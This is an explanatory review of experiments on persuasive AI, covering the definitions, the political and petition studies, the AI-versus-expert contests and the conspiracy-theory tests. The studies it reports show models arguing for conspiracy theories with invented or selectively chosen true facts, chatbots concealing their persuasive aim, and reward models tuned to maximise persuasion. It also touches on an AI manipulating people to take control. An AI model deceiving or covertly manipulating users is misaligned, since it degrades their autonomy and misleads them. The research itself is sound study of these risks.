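# Persuasive AI and human collective action: shared goals, divergent aims and the evidence

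## What persuasive AI is, and whose goals it can serve

Persuasive AI is artificial intelligence that changes people's beliefs, attitudes or actions by communicating with them. The term usually refers to chatbots that run on large language models, which generate text and can converse on almost any subject. Researchers have studied their use in persuading people about politics, health, personal finance and charitable giving. Some of these systems serve their users' goals, for example by coaching a person who hopes to exercise more. Others serve the goals of a campaign, a company or a government. A more speculative concern is that a future system might persuade people in pursuit of goals nobody gave it.

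A British adult might chat with an AI system for ten minutes about how farmers house breeding pigs, then go to a campaign group's website and sign a petition with their name and email address. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) put thousands of people in roughly this position, with real petitions and conversations that lasted seven minutes on average. Whether the person's mind changed, whether the conversation got them to act, and whose aim the signature served are three separate questions.

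A chatbot may convince someone that pigs need more room without getting them to sign a petition. Another person may have held that view for years without acting on it, then sign because the chatbot asked. The second case is an example of mobilisation, which means getting people to act when they already agree. Political scientists distinguish this from changing minds. If enough people sign to achieve something that none of them could have achieved alone, they have taken collective action.

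The chatbot argued for signing because the researchers had instructed it to. They had also told it not to reveal that it was trying to persuade anyone, though they told participants the truth afterwards. A signer who already cared about pigs may still have got what they wanted.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

The most widely used definitions in this field come from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper largely from Google DeepMind. The paper defines persuasion as influence over a belief or action that a person can, at least in theory, resist. It defines coercion as influence through an incentive that a person cannot resist, such as an imminent threat of violence.

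Persuasion can be rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion provides relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Deception is the kind of manipulation that instils a false belief. A chatbot that accurately describes the size of a pig's crate is persuading rationally, and one that invents a statistic about crates is deceiving. A chatbot that hints that the user's friends would think less of them for refusing to sign a petition is manipulating them, even if it says nothing false. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) also treats nudging as a separate category, in which the layout of the options is changed, as when a box on a web form is already ticked.

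On this view, manipulation causes "process harm", which is damage to a person's autonomy, whatever the result. "Outcome harm" comes from the resulting belief or act, and rational persuasion can cause it too. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who accepts good arguments for feeding a child a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. In the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind raises the opposite case, influence that gets people to drop bad habits or eat better. The two positions are compatible, because a good result may outweigh the wrong of manipulating someone but does not turn the manipulation into rational persuasion.

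Writers define persuasion differently. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, limits "persuasion" to giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, which excludes manipulation. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, prefer a broader definition that includes manipulation, partly because a persuader told only to change someone's opinion will probably use both. Philosophers also dispute whether manipulation has to be hidden. This matters for the petition chats because Akbulut and colleagues make transparent goals part of rational persuasion. By that standard, a chatbot that conceals its purpose is not persuading rationally, even if every argument it gives is sound.

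The hardest case is a flood of true but selective facts. Suppose four of ten studies of a policy found a benefit and six found none. A chatbot that accurately describes only the four has said nothing false, but a listener who takes them as typical will come away with a false belief. Lawyers and campaigners select their facts all the time, and audiences allow for it, but the practice is much harder to defend when listeners do not know they are hearing one side. Jones and Bergen use selective facts as their example of where there may be "no bright line" between rational persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the ways to alter a person's choice environment, and give that group an intermediate risk of harm, below outright deception. The Oxford philosopher Thomas Mitchell argues that campaigners are also liable to mislead people when they decide who sees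 which argument, even if they use only rational persuasion.

The question of definition matters in practice because the method that moves opinions most, supplying facts and evidence, is also the hardest to classify. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared prompting strategies and found that instructing a model to do this was 27% more persuasive than simply instructing it to be as persuasive as possible.

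Raters also struggle to identify statements that are true but misleading. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which humans and language models tried to steer people towards right or wrong answers. Judges then labelled what the persuaders had done, and they agreed less about misleading statements than about any other category, with agreement scores of 0.36 and 0.44 on scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements but no false ones. Political argument may offer more opportunities to mislead with true statements, because a speaker can usually find real facts for either side.

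### How a language model comes to argue for something

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers used to predict what comes next in a text. In pre-training, the developer (the company that trains the model) runs it over hundreds of billions of words or more and adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions. Some of that text is persuasive writing, so the model learns its patterns. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a narrower target. For example, people may rate the model's replies, and the developer then uses a procedure called reinforcement learning to make the highly rated kinds of reply more likely.

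The finished model still needs instructions, which often come from a deployer, the person or organisation that makes the system available to users. The deployer writes a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation that the user normally does not see. It might tell the model to answer questions about train times, or to persuade the user to donate to a charity.

Persuasive behaviour can enter at any of these stages. Jones and Bergen name three routes: imitation of examples in the training data, direct reward for persuasive replies, and instructions in the prompt. They similarly distinguish two ways a model can produce falsehoods. It may do so by accident, which researchers call hallucination. It may also produce true or false statements depending on which better satisfies its instructions or rewards, which they call strategic deception. Their approach lets us discuss a system's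 aims in terms of what its behaviour responds to, without first settling whether a language model has beliefs or intentions.

### How an experiment measures persuasion

A before-and-after comparison is not enough to show that a chatbot persuaded anyone, because people's answers drift for other reasons. Researchers therefore use a control group. Suppose, to invent a case, that a town is debating whether to open its library on Sundays, and researchers recruit 1,000 residents. A random draw sends 500 of them to a chatbot with instructions to argue for Sunday opening. The other 500, the control group, talk to the same chatbot about recycling. Everyone rates Sunday opening from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. The average goes from 50 to 60 among those who heard the argument and from 50 to 52 in the control group, so the persuasive effect is

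(60 − 50) − (52 − 50) = 8 points.

The control group's two-point shift might come just from thinking about the library twice. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the same shift should have affected both groups, and subtracting the control group's result removes it.

When the outcome is an action, researchers measure the effect as the difference between the percentages of each group who take it. If 150 of the 500 people who heard the argument sign a petition (30%) and 100 of the 500 in the control group do (20%), the effect is 10 percentage points. The same result can be described as a 50% increase in signing, which sounds much larger. The effect is a net average, so researchers cannot tell from it which of the 150 would have signed anyway.

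A different random draw would have given a slightly different result, and a confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. For the library petition the usual 95% interval is

10 ± 1.96 × 100 × √(0.3 × 0.7/500 + 0.2 × 0.8/500) ≈ 10 ± 5.3,

or about 4.7 to 15.3 percentage points. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true effect. Halving the width takes four times as many people, which is one reason these studies recruit thousands. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI moved attitudes 5.9 percentage points further than professional canvassers did, with an interval from 4.3 to 7.5. The interval excludes zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. But 5.9 points is AI's lead over another persuader, and its effect compared with no persuasion at all is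 a separate figure.

The measured effect also depends on what the control group does. In the petition experiments, the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject, so the effect includes everything the persuasive conversation did. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group static information cards that already favoured one side, so their comparison measures only what a conversation adds to reading one-sided material. A smaller effect in the second design would not by itself mean that the AI was less persuasive.

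### Where the aim comes from

None of these measurements shows whose purpose the persuasion served. The purpose can be that of the people being persuaded. El-Sayed and colleagues point to the demand for persuasive techniques in weight management, education and skills training, where customers willingly submit to them. The same can be true of a group, such as neighbours who all want a flood defence but have each been waiting for the others to act first.

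An aim can also come from the deployer, who decides what a particular chatbot argues for, or from the developer, who decides what the underlying model will and will not argue for. Jones and Bergen worry that chatbots could be funded by advertising, as search engines have been, and that control over their biases could go to the highest bidder. Researchers call it misuse when people use a system to do deliberate harm, such as writing emails that trick victims out of money.

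Finally, an aim may arise in the system itself. A misaligned aim is a goal that a system pursues although its developers and users did not intend it and would reject it. Jones and Bergen give the modest example of a system that learns in training to produce plausible statements instead of true ones. A more dramatic case is a system with long-term aims of its own. Such a system would have a reason to recruit people, the argument goes, because human help is useful for almost any goal.

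In practice the sources overlap. Researchers chose the petitions, but participants who already supported the cause shared the aim. Whether the method is honest is also a separate question from whether the aim is shared. A deployer can use accurate arguments to sell a product that the buyer will regret, and a chatbot can lie to someone to get them to do what they already wanted to do.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described a possibility that fits none of these sources well. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he said that he worries less about villains or rebellious machines than about a single model that talks to the whole world, learns from it continually, and subtly convinces everyone of something with no intention behind it. His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that in his experience as a professor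 people are pretty hard to persuade, but neither man offered data to support his view.

There is no single agreed list of human values against which to judge a persuasive AI's aims. The petitions that Hackenburg and colleagues used included calls to let asylum seekers work, to match seats in parliament to vote shares, and to oppose facial recognition. Each has sincere supporters and opponents, so a chatbot that gathers signatures for one of them advances some people's values and works against other people's. El-Sayed and colleagues note that what counts as acceptable persuasion also varies between individuals and contexts and over time. Anyone who calls an aim "divergent" therefore needs to say whose values it diverges from, though some aims, such as defrauding the listener, diverge from nearly everyone's.

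### How the worry developed

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed "social manipulation" among six abilities that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, lists its uses as escaping human control, getting support and encouraging the courses of action that the AI wants. On 25 October 2023, Altman wrote that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this "may lead to some very strange outcomes". AI has since out-persuaded elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers in text conversations, and its advantage over the canvassers extended to charitable giving. Researchers had told the AI what to argue for in those contests, so the results bear on Altman's forecast about ability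 much more than on Bostrom's scenario, in which the AI has plans of its own. Simon accepts the findings but doubts that they will translate into influence on the scale many people fear, because getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening.

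## How a conversation with AI changes what people believe

Before 2025, experiments gave little reason to think that AI persuaded people better than humans did. Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, found them about equally persuasive. The older one, by Huang and Wang, covered 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that this meta-analysis found no difference between AI and human communicators in their influence on perceptions, attitudes or behaviour, but that AI was worse at changing people's intentions.

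*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared language models directly with humans. It measured the difference in persuasiveness with Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual answers. Researchers usually call a g of 0.2 small, and here it was 0.02 in AI's favour, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

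The individual results varied far more than chance would explain. The studies tested models ranging from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in seven of the twelve comparisons people read only one message. When Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for model, topic and format together, conversations did much better than single messages, but they warn that twelve results are too few for an analysis with so many variables. Their search ended in May 2025, so the finding of equality applies mostly to older models and often to short texts.

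*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither conversation with an AI nor tailoring a message to its reader was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. It took a much larger study to detect the difference.

### Size, training, prompts and personalisation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025 by Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues, reports three experiments in which UK adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The model argued for a position chosen in advance. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) reports nearly 77,000 participants, but that figure (76,977 in the paper) counts people once for each experiment they joined. The experiments included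 42,357 different people.

Some participants read a 200-word message written by a model instead of talking to one. GPT-4.5's message moved opinions by 6.9 points on the 0–100 scale, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points more than the message did. For GPT-4o, the difference was 2.9 points. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although people could leave after two exchanges and still be paid.

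The team then varied the persuader's features one at a time, starting with model size, measured by the computation used in pre-training. Each tenfold increase in computation was associated with about 1.6 more points of persuasion. The pattern was clear among open models that the team had fine-tuned identically. Among commercial models, which companies fine-tune by their own undisclosed methods, the gain was only 0.3 points and could easily have been zero. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points the team estimated a hundredfold increase in computation would add.

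The researchers also tried two ways of training models to persuade. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment made no detectable difference. The other method used a second model, called a reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least twelve replies and the reward model picked the most promising one. This added 2.3 points to the open models' baseline of 7.3, but only about 0.6 to the commercial models' baseline of 9.8.

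With the reward model's help, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, persuaded people at least as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues conclude that people with modest computing resources could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial ones. The result only partly supports this, because the reward model that helped choose the small model's words was itself a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

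Personalisation mattered least, despite the attention it has had since the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The team told some models what the participant thought and why, and trained others on data that included age, education and party. Across all methods, personalisation added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) had found no significant benefit from tailoring GPT-4's messages, but the later study was large enough to detect a small one. These results suggest that an argument that works on one person works about as well on most others.

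Prompts made more difference. Asking the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just telling it to be persuasive, raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, a 27% gain. Two well-regarded campaigning techniques did worse than the bare instruction: moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before offering any argument. This may be due more to how language models carry out the techniques than to the techniques themselves.

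To estimate how persuasive AI could be with the best combination of settings, the team used machine learning to pick out the 500 conversations predicted to be the most persuasive. Those conversations moved people by 15.9 points on average, and moved those who had started out opposed by 26.1 points. These are large effects for a few minutes' conversation, but *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, described AI as effectively persuasive, "although not extraordinarily" so.

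### Election experiments

Changing people's minds about presidential candidates should be harder than changing their minds about a given policy, because most people have thought more about the candidates. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, published in *Nature* the same month, reports experiments that randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. In the American experiment, which Vargiu and Nai describe in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model instructed to be respectful, stick to facts and adapt its arguments to the person's stated preferences.

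The health news site The Doctor Will See You Now reports that the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump AI moved Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. The site gives sample sizes of 1,530 people for Canada and 2,118 for Poland. Facts worked better than talking about the candidates' personalities, according to the news release carried by Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, and the UK study also found an advantage for facts.

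Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects did not depend on hiding its purpose. The models made some false claims despite their instructions, and a press summary from Nature Asia reports that models supporting right-wing candidates made more of them in all three countries. Vargiu and Nai suggest that persuasion by AI can exploit imbalances in what the models "know". If so, a campaign could mislead voters unintentionally because its model has less accurate material to draw on.

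### The contest with human experts

The *Science* and *Nature* experiments compared AI with no conversation, neutral chat or written messages, so they did not show whether a skilled person would have done as well in the same chat window. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested this between October 2025 and May 2026. People rated one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100, then talked by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

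The researchers recruited four groups of people to compete against the AI. The first was a random group of online survey workers. The second was roughly the top tenth of 1,154 survey workers who had competed in a four-round tournament of 9,475 conversations. The third was a group of elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues themselves, spent about eight hours on paid research, and could earn performance bonuses as well as a first prize of £1,000. The fourth was a group of 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had each held a median of around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

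| Human persuaders | Number | Effect compared with neutral chat (points) | AI's lead over them (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

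All the human groups changed people's minds, but the AI was more persuasive than any of them. Its 4.6-point lead over the debaters in the table comes from pooling the AI's results across experiments. When the researchers compared the debaters with the AI in the same experiment, the lead was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

In two four-hour coaching sessions, the debaters could practise against the AI, look up how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and see what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and used more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

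Because an average can hide a few very persuasive people, the researchers also estimated each person's effect in the first two experiments, counting the coached debaters twice. The highest of the 318 estimates, 9.9 points for a coached debater, was below the AI's average of 13.9. AI was also more persuasive than people on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among listeners who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various human groups.

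In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others, which suggests that the humans did not lose because they argued when they should have listened.

The contest tested only typed conversations between strangers, so it doesn't show that AI is more persuasive than people in general. A friend or a family doctor has advantages that no debater had. Much of the effect had also faded when the researchers contacted people again months later.

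### Claim density

The best clue to why AI won is how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, while elite debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. A persuader who writes more can make more claims. Researchers call the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation its claim density. "The library closed on Sundays in 2011" counts as a claim whether or not it is true, but "Everyone deserves a good library" does not, because nobody can check it.

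Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had already found that strategies with higher claim density tended to be more persuasive. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The average correlation was 0.77 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship), but its interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99, so the strength of the link was uncertain. The study compared only AI persuaders, so it left open whether claim density could explain a gap between AI and humans.

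In the contest with experts, the researchers tested the idea by slowing the AI down. They made it wait about 92 seconds before each reply and told it to write messages of human length. Language models follow word limits loosely, so every day the researchers reset the target to bring the overall average back into line:

new target = (human average − share collected × AI's average so far) ÷ (1 − share collected)

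If the human average is 51 words and the AI has averaged 60 over the first half of the conversations, the target for the second half is (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 42 words. In practice, the slowed AI averaged 55 words.

The AI led coached debaters by 4.1 points at full speed, but when it was slowed to human speed the difference was 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Because the computer assigned listeners at random, this is good evidence that the length and speed of the AI's replies caused its lead. Listeners did not give up on the slower AI, since conversations at both speeds had almost the same number of exchanges.

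The restrictions also cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Listeners' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the chat and felt understood fell by about half as much. People also found the slowed AI more human.

A further comparison covered thirteen groups of persuaders, some human and some AI. The number of claims, measured on a logarithmic scale (where going from 10 to 20 counts the same as going from 20 to 40), accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between AI and humans.

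This makes claim density a strong candidate for the explanation but doesn't prove it. The restrictions simultaneously reduced the number of words, lengthened the pauses and reduced the number of claims. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, but the researchers never varied the number of claims while holding length and speed fixed. A long reply that arrives instantly may also leave the listener less time to think of objections.

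Arithmetic on the published figures suggests that the number of claims cannot fully explain persuasion. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies that they went from roughly three to between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12 but was only as persuasive as they were, so the debaters seem to have persuaded people more per claim. The gain per claim also shrinks as the number of claims grows. At 0.3 points each, the full-speed AI's 25 extra claims should have added 7.5 points, but it beat its slowed version by only 4.2.

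Other evidence is less favourable to the theory. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared seven models on two issues and found that instructing them to provide information did not make them more persuasive overall. The instruction helped Claude and Grok models but made GPT models less persuasive. Explicit sources and numbers were not associated with larger changes of opinion, but calls to action were. These links between content and persuasion are correlations, and two issues is far fewer than the 707 studied elsewhere. Still, the results suggest that asking for more facts does not reliably make every model more persuasive.

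Even if the number of claims is what persuades people, it could work in at least three ways. Each claim might add a little weight. A longer list might be more likely to include the one point the listener cares about. Or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of the items. The contest's data cannot separate these possibilities. The difference matters because someone persuaded by the one point they care about is reasoning better than someone impressed by the length of the list.

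If the theory is right, humans might catch up by delivering facts faster. In the experiment, human persuaders could not paste text or type while they waited for an answer. A campaigner pasting from a file of prepared facts could be much faster than the debaters were.

### Whether truth has an advantage

Listeners in the contest mostly could not tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot, and about as strongly associated with persuasion. The total number of claims predicted a persuader's success better than the number of accurate claims did.

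Judging a claim during a conversation is hard for anyone. A reply of nearly 300 words may contain half a dozen claims, and checking even one means leaving the chat to search for it.

In the UK study of 19 models, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found no sign that inaccurate claims made the models more persuasive, after controlling for the total number of claims. They also told one model to make things up. It became no more persuasive, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying makes a model more persuasive.

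The models in that study were fairly accurate overall, with 81% of claims rated more true than false, but accuracy tended to fall when the researchers pushed for persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when told to provide information, and in 78% under other instructions. The reward model that made open models more persuasive also made them slightly less accurate. False claims look like a by-product of trying to make so many claims, so a developer could perhaps improve accuracy without losing much persuasive power.

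### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Political positions are rarely just true or false, so they are a poor subject for testing whether true claims persuade people more than false ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) used conspiracy theories instead. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each described a theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the US government was behind the 9/11 attacks. To take part, they had to rate their belief between 25 and 75 out of 100. An automated check rated about nine-tenths of the theories false. Participants were randomly assigned an AI that argued either against their theory ("debunking") or for it ("bunking"). In three of the experiments, the researchers explicitly allowed the AI to invent evidence.

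Starting with people who are uncertain makes the comparison between bunking and debunking fair, because their belief has about as much room to rise as to fall. The study had no control group, so the researchers measured the size of each effect by comparing belief before and after the conversation. They justify this with earlier experiments in which people who talked to an AI about something else hardly changed their belief. The comparison between bunking and debunking does not need that justification, because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other.

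The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that researchers had retrained to remove nearly all of its safeguards. Bunking raised belief by 13.6 points and debunking lowered it by 12.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o that OpenAI then offered to the public, which promoted the theories just as readily. The two effects were again similar, with bunking raising belief by 11.9 points and debunking lowering it by 12.9.

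Debunking had one advantage over bunking that the averages concealed, because it more often changed people's beliefs by a large amount. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for bunking. Debunking more often got someone to drop the theory almost completely, while bunking nudged many people towards thinking there might be something in it.

People did not seem to hold the falsehoods against the AI. In the first experiment, they rated the bunking AI's arguments as stronger than the debunking AI's (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8) and said it gave them more new information. The bunking AI was agreeing with a suspicion they already had, which is socially easier than challenging one. However, an analysis that pooled all four experiments found higher ratings for debunking.

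For ethical reasons, everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory then learned that the AI had probably misled them, and a second AI corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, belief also ended below its starting point. So these beliefs were not hard to correct, at least within minutes and by an AI that had the full transcript. People who meet a misleading chatbot in ordinary life have no second AI assigned to correct it, and the experiments do not show what a correction would do after someone had believed the theory for a week.

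In the third experiment, the researchers told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but bunking, or arguing for the theory, now raised it by only 4.6. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of bunking conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory. It often set out to present true facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was about 64% as large as it had been without the instruction.

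It did this even though only about 6% of its claims in favour of the theories were clearly false, compared with 23% for the same model without the instruction. It selected suggestive facts and left out their context, which Costello and colleagues call "paltering". A fact-checker who examined the claims one at a time would have passed nearly all of them. Definitions of manipulation have trouble covering this kind of flood of true but selective facts, and this result measures how well it works.

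*Refusal.* The instruction also doesn't stop someone who wants to mislead, because they would leave it out. The fourth experiment therefore tested developers' built-in safeguards by giving four newer models permission to lie and recording what they did.

| Model | Argued for the theory when told to | Claims for the theory that were false | Change in belief when told to promote it (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
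| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Three of the models promoted the theories more effectively than GPT-4o had. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it was told to promote, and people came away believing it less. OpenAI made both GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, which had complied, so the developer alone does not explain the difference. GPT-5.2 was also able to persuade people, since it lowered their belief in the theories. A developer can evidently build a capable model that will not promote such theories when told to, but three leading developers had not done so with the versions tested.

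Claude's claims were false less than half as often as Grok's or Gemini's, and Claude raised belief by at least as much. This fits the other evidence that making things up adds little to an argument's persuasiveness.

Across all four experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were somewhat harder to persuade. Politics, religion and age made no reliable difference. Using AI often may make people somewhat more cautious, though frequent users probably differ from other people in other ways too.

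The fourth experiment also asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. Debunking had a clearly larger effect than bunking. After debunking, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one against it rose by 22.2 points. After bunking, willingness to share a supporting post rose by about 9 points with Claude and with Grok, though neither increase was quite statistically significant. It did not clearly change with Gemini. In conversations where the model followed its instructions, debunking shifted posts about three times as much as bunking did.

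Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care over what they say in public because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. However, nobody posted anything in the experiment, and it included only people who began unsure, who may be more cautious than committed believers. If the result holds outside the laboratory, it would favour efforts such as those in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026), which use AI to debunk new theories while they are still spreading. The experiment also shows that a conversation can change someone's belief by 20 points and hardly affect what they are willing to do about it.

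## How a conversation gets people to act

Acting on a view takes more time, effort or money than stating it in a survey, so people hold many views that they never act on. A message can even move opinion and action in opposite directions. *Voter Confidence and Electoral Participation* (Cao and Athey, 2024) describes a field experiment with 14,000 voters before the 2022 American midterm elections. Telling voters that both parties oversee the electoral process raised their trust by 5 percentage points but lowered turnout by 1.4 points. Cao and Athey suggest that moderates, once reassured, felt that their own vote was less necessary.

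Until recently, almost all experiments on AI persuasion measured only attitudes. The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues measured both attitudes and actions, so they can show whether the two change together.

### Two experiments with real petitions

The first experiment ran in September 2025 with 8,000 UK adults, and the second in March 2026 with 9,950. Some people took part in both, so the total was 14,779 different people. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of eight live petitions, run by organisations such as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, the Woodland Trust and Save the Children. About a fifth of participants formed the control group and chatted with an AI about fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners. The others talked to a leading model instructed to get them to sign.

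After the chat, participants could say whether they wanted to sign the petition. Those who said yes went on to a form, where they had to enter their first name, last name and email address, accept email updates from the organisation and click "Sign this petition". They could stop at any point, and only people who completed every step counted as having signed. The signatures went to the real campaigns.

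In the first experiment, people who had talked to the persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than the control group. In the second, the difference was 19.7 points. The researchers changed the models, two of the petitions and most of the instructions between the experiments, so the increase can't be attributed to any one change. Better instructions cannot account for all of it, because the effect of the one instruction used in both experiments, to give facts about the issue, also rose from about 12 points to 16.2.

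Because the control group talked about something else, these effects combine the influence of the argument with that of explaining the petition and asking people to sign it. A leaflet or a volunteer with a clipboard would also have explained the petition and asked for signatures, but the experiments included neither. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed other randomised experiments on petition signing and found that their own effects were comparable to those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, and in many cases larger. They caution that the reviewed experiments differ considerably.

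### Eight ways to ask for a signature

The second experiment compared eight strategies from persuasion research, with about 1,000 people for each. The examples in this table are invented, and all concern the Woodland Trust's petition to protect trees.

| Strategy | What the model had to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy or outrage with vivid images | "Picture the oak you climbed as a child, cut down in a morning for a car park." |
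| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | "When this chat closes, the form will open. Fill it in then, before you do anything else." |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | "You sound like someone who does something about the things they care about." |
| Commitment escalation | Get agreement to small statements, then larger ones | "Do you enjoy having woods nearby? Should the law protect them? Will you put your name to that?" |
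| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | "If your local wood goes next year, how will you feel about having skipped this?" |
| Information about the issue | Give facts, evidence and expert findings about the cause | "An ancient wood takes centuries to form, so new saplings cannot replace it." |
| Information about impact | Show what an individual's action achieves | "The last petition like this reached 50,000 names, and the minister agreed to a meeting." |
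| Combined ("Mega") | Choose freely from all the strategies during the conversation | The model might start with facts, then help the person plan. |

All eight strategies produced more signatures than the neutral chat. The combined strategy had the largest effect, at 23.7 percentage points, followed by implementation intentions at 21.2 and commitment escalation at 20.6. Information about the issue had the smallest, at 16.2.

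Information about the issue ranked last even though it was among the best strategies for changing attitudes. In the first experiment, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), compared with 0.07 for instructions drawn at random from a pool of 200. But it raised signing by about 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the random instructions. In previous experiments, an AI that filled a conversation with checkable claims changed more minds, but here the same approach had no advantage in getting people to act.

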